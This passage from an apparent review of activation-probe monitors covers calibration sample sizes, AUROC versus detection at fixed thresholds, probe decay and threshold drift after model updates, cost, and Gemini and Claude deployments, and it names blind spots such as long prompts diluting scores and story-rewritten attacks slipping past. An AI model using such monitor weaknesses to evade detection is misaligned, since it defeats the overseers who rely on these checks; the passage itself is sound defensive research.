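*m* ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log 0.95 = 58.4

At least 59 cases are therefore needed. A 10% limit needs 29, a 1% limit needs 299, and a 0.1% limit needs 2,995. The web-agent setting had 23 independent ordinary cases, too few even for the 10% limit. Gao's procedure raises no alarms when there are too few cases, and he does not count the resulting false-positive rate of zero as a success.

With exactly 59 cases, the threshold would flag only about 1.7% of new ordinary cases on average, so meeting the guarantee means missing more deviations. More cases allow a looser threshold. With 100, Gao could use the second-highest score and still meet the 5% limit, and with 372 he could use the twelfth-highest.

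The calculation assumes that the calibration cases are independent and come from the same distribution as the cases seen in use. The hijacking test had enough calibration cases for a 10% limit and still exceeded that limit.

### A better alarm with a lower AUROC

The probe with the higher AUROC can be the worse alarm. Gao retrained the refusal probe with an objective that rewards good ranking only at false-positive rates from 0 to 10%. Retraining lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting, the probe caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, and its false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%.

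This can happen because false-positive rates up to 10% cover only a tenth of the width of the ROC curve. Raising the true-positive rate by three percentage points throughout that range adds 0.003 to AUROC. A slightly worse ranking of the other ordinary cases can easily outweigh that gain.

It is one example, and Gao had already seen the test results when he tried it. A similar probe aimed at the 5% setting lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%. Training for the range of interest therefore does not reliably improve detection, and the developer still has to measure detection at the chosen threshold.

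### How far the audit's verdict reaches

In Gao's assessment, the high-stakes and refusal probes support the second claim, the two agent probes support only the first, and none supports a working alarm. The last result is weaker evidence against probes than it may appear. Gao required a detection rate of at least 80% at both settings, but did not derive this threshold from the consequences of missed deviations or false alarms. He also required a minimum test size fixed in advance, which the high-stakes and refusal analyses lacked, so they would have failed at any detection rate.

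The agent tests cover one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and the hijacking test uses one kind of attack and 38 of its planned 40 cases. The settings are not a random sample of uses for probes, and none of the tests includes attackers who adapt to the monitor. Gao didn't measure the burden of reviewing or blocking, so the audit can't show whether a particular probe would be worth using. He explicitly rejects the conclusion that probes fail in general.

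### After an update to the monitored model

A probe is trained on one version of a model, but developers often modify the model afterwards. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small models, then applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update to the models. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes requests, personal information and requests that the model should refuse. Repeating this with different layers and random seeds gave 2,520 comparisons.

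Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, did little damage to the probes. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of comparisons and never dropped below 0.70. Fine-tuning did much more damage. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of comparisons with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and in 54% with QLoRA, which fine-tunes a quantised model. With either method, about 14% of probes ended up with an AUROC below 0.70.

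Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with a large drop in 57% of comparisons, while probes for requests the model should refuse had a large drop in 8%. The change in AUROC understates how much detection fell at low false-positive rates. For high-stakes requests, AUROC fell by a median of only 0.014, but detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

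Duan then predicted which probes would decay, using only information available before testing the updated model, such as the kind of update, the layer and how well the probe originally separated the two groups. For kinds of update absent from the predictor's training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, versus 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a model absent from that data, the correlations were closer, at 0.67 and 0.64. Such predictions can help a developer decide which probes to check first, but they don't replace the checks.

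To repair a probe, Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the mapped activations. Of the 216 probes tested, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. A probe only had to recover half of its lost AUROC to count as repaired, but the typical probe recovered nearly all of it. Probes for harmful requests, for example, returned to an AUROC of about 0.95, the same as before the update. Fine-tuning had moved the information to different directions in the activations without erasing it.

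### When ranking survives but the threshold doesn't

Duan judged decay and repair by AUROC, which misses a common failure. Suppose ordinary scores follow a standard Gaussian distribution and the threshold is 2.33, which flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1 to every score, AUROC stays the same but the false-positive rate rises to about 9%.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that a probe's false-positive rate can change when a publicly released model is updated. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the same probes and thresholds to updated models in 18 tests. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. None of the 18 probes counted as stale under Duan's AUROC criteria.

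The largest increase in false alarms, from 1.0% to 15.1%, came when an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B replaced the original. AUROC slipped from 0.917 to 0.911. A later update to the instruction-tuned model cut false alarms to about a twentieth of their previous rate, but detection also fell from 74% to 37%, so an operator who tracked only the number of alarms might have mistaken the change for an improvement.

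Eight of the ten increases occurred in a group of nine tests where most updates turned a base model into an assistant. The other nine tests mostly involved updates to existing assistants, and only three of them showed a large change in either direction. The two groups also differed in their data and in how the model received the prompts, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

This problem is easy to find and fix. A developer can keep a set of harmless prompts, score them with the updated model and estimate the new false-positive rate from the mean and spread of the scores. In a larger set of tests covering many layers, this check caught 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, while a rule based on AUROC caught 2%. Setting a new threshold on the same prompts brought the average false-positive rate to within 4% of its target in all nine tests of the first group.

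Duan's repair does not fix the threshold by itself, so a developer who realigns a probe should reset the threshold afterwards. When Shire and Kim mapped the activations with one standard fitting method, the false-positive rate still missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests, and a second method failed in 13.

### Cost and speed

Probes are attractive mainly because the monitored model has already computed their input. Gao found that capturing activations caused no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time, and a delay of less than 0.1% when it handled eight at once. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

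Other comparisons also favour probes. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) reports detection competitive with text monitors at much lower additional cost. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes for sabotage and deception outperformed every text monitor that saw only the model's actions, though the paper warns that false positives may be a problem in realistic use. *Doomed from the Start* (2026), which uses probes to stop agent runs that are likely to fail, notes that fitting a probe takes little compute but collecting labelled runs can be expensive, especially an independent set for certifying the result.

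### Probes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind now uses probes in public versions of Gemini. In the research behind them, Kramár and colleagues picked thresholds that minimised a weighted average of errors on validation data, rather than choosing by AUROC. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions.

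They also trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest weighted validation error. On average, its weighted test error was 0.8 percentage points lower than the median version's, but it was often much worse than the best version on the test data, which came from different sources. Changing the type of probe lowered the error more, from 6.4% for the simplest to 2.5% for the best.

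The worst failures came from long prompts. A probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% in long ones, where a harmful request may be surrounded by hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. A probe that used only the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. Averaging over ten tokens at a time and taking the highest average worked better, missing 3% of long attacks and flagging 1.2% of ordinary long prompts.

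Even that probe would be hard to use alone. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts and caught 91% of short attacks, so if one prompt in a thousand were an attack, only about 12% of its alarms would be correct. It also missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the probe's score for clear cases and sending uncertain ones to a language model. One such combination cost about a fiftieth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and had a lower error, although the uncertainty ranges for the error overlap.

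Anthropic tested a similar arrangement on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe checked every exchange and sent about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system then combined both scores and flagged 0.05% of all exchanges. A 5.5% alarm rate would be too high if each alarm blocked a user, but it is acceptable when an alarm only triggers a second check.

The probe mainly reduced computation. The system used about a fortieth as much computation as a single large classifier, and an eighth as much as an earlier two-stage system without a probe. The earlier system flagged slightly less traffic, 0.036%, so adding the probe did not reduce refusals.

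The share of live traffic a system flags doesn't measure how many attacks it misses. Anthropic estimated the system's robustness separately by having people attack it for about 1,700 hours. The attackers found one serious weakness but no method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.
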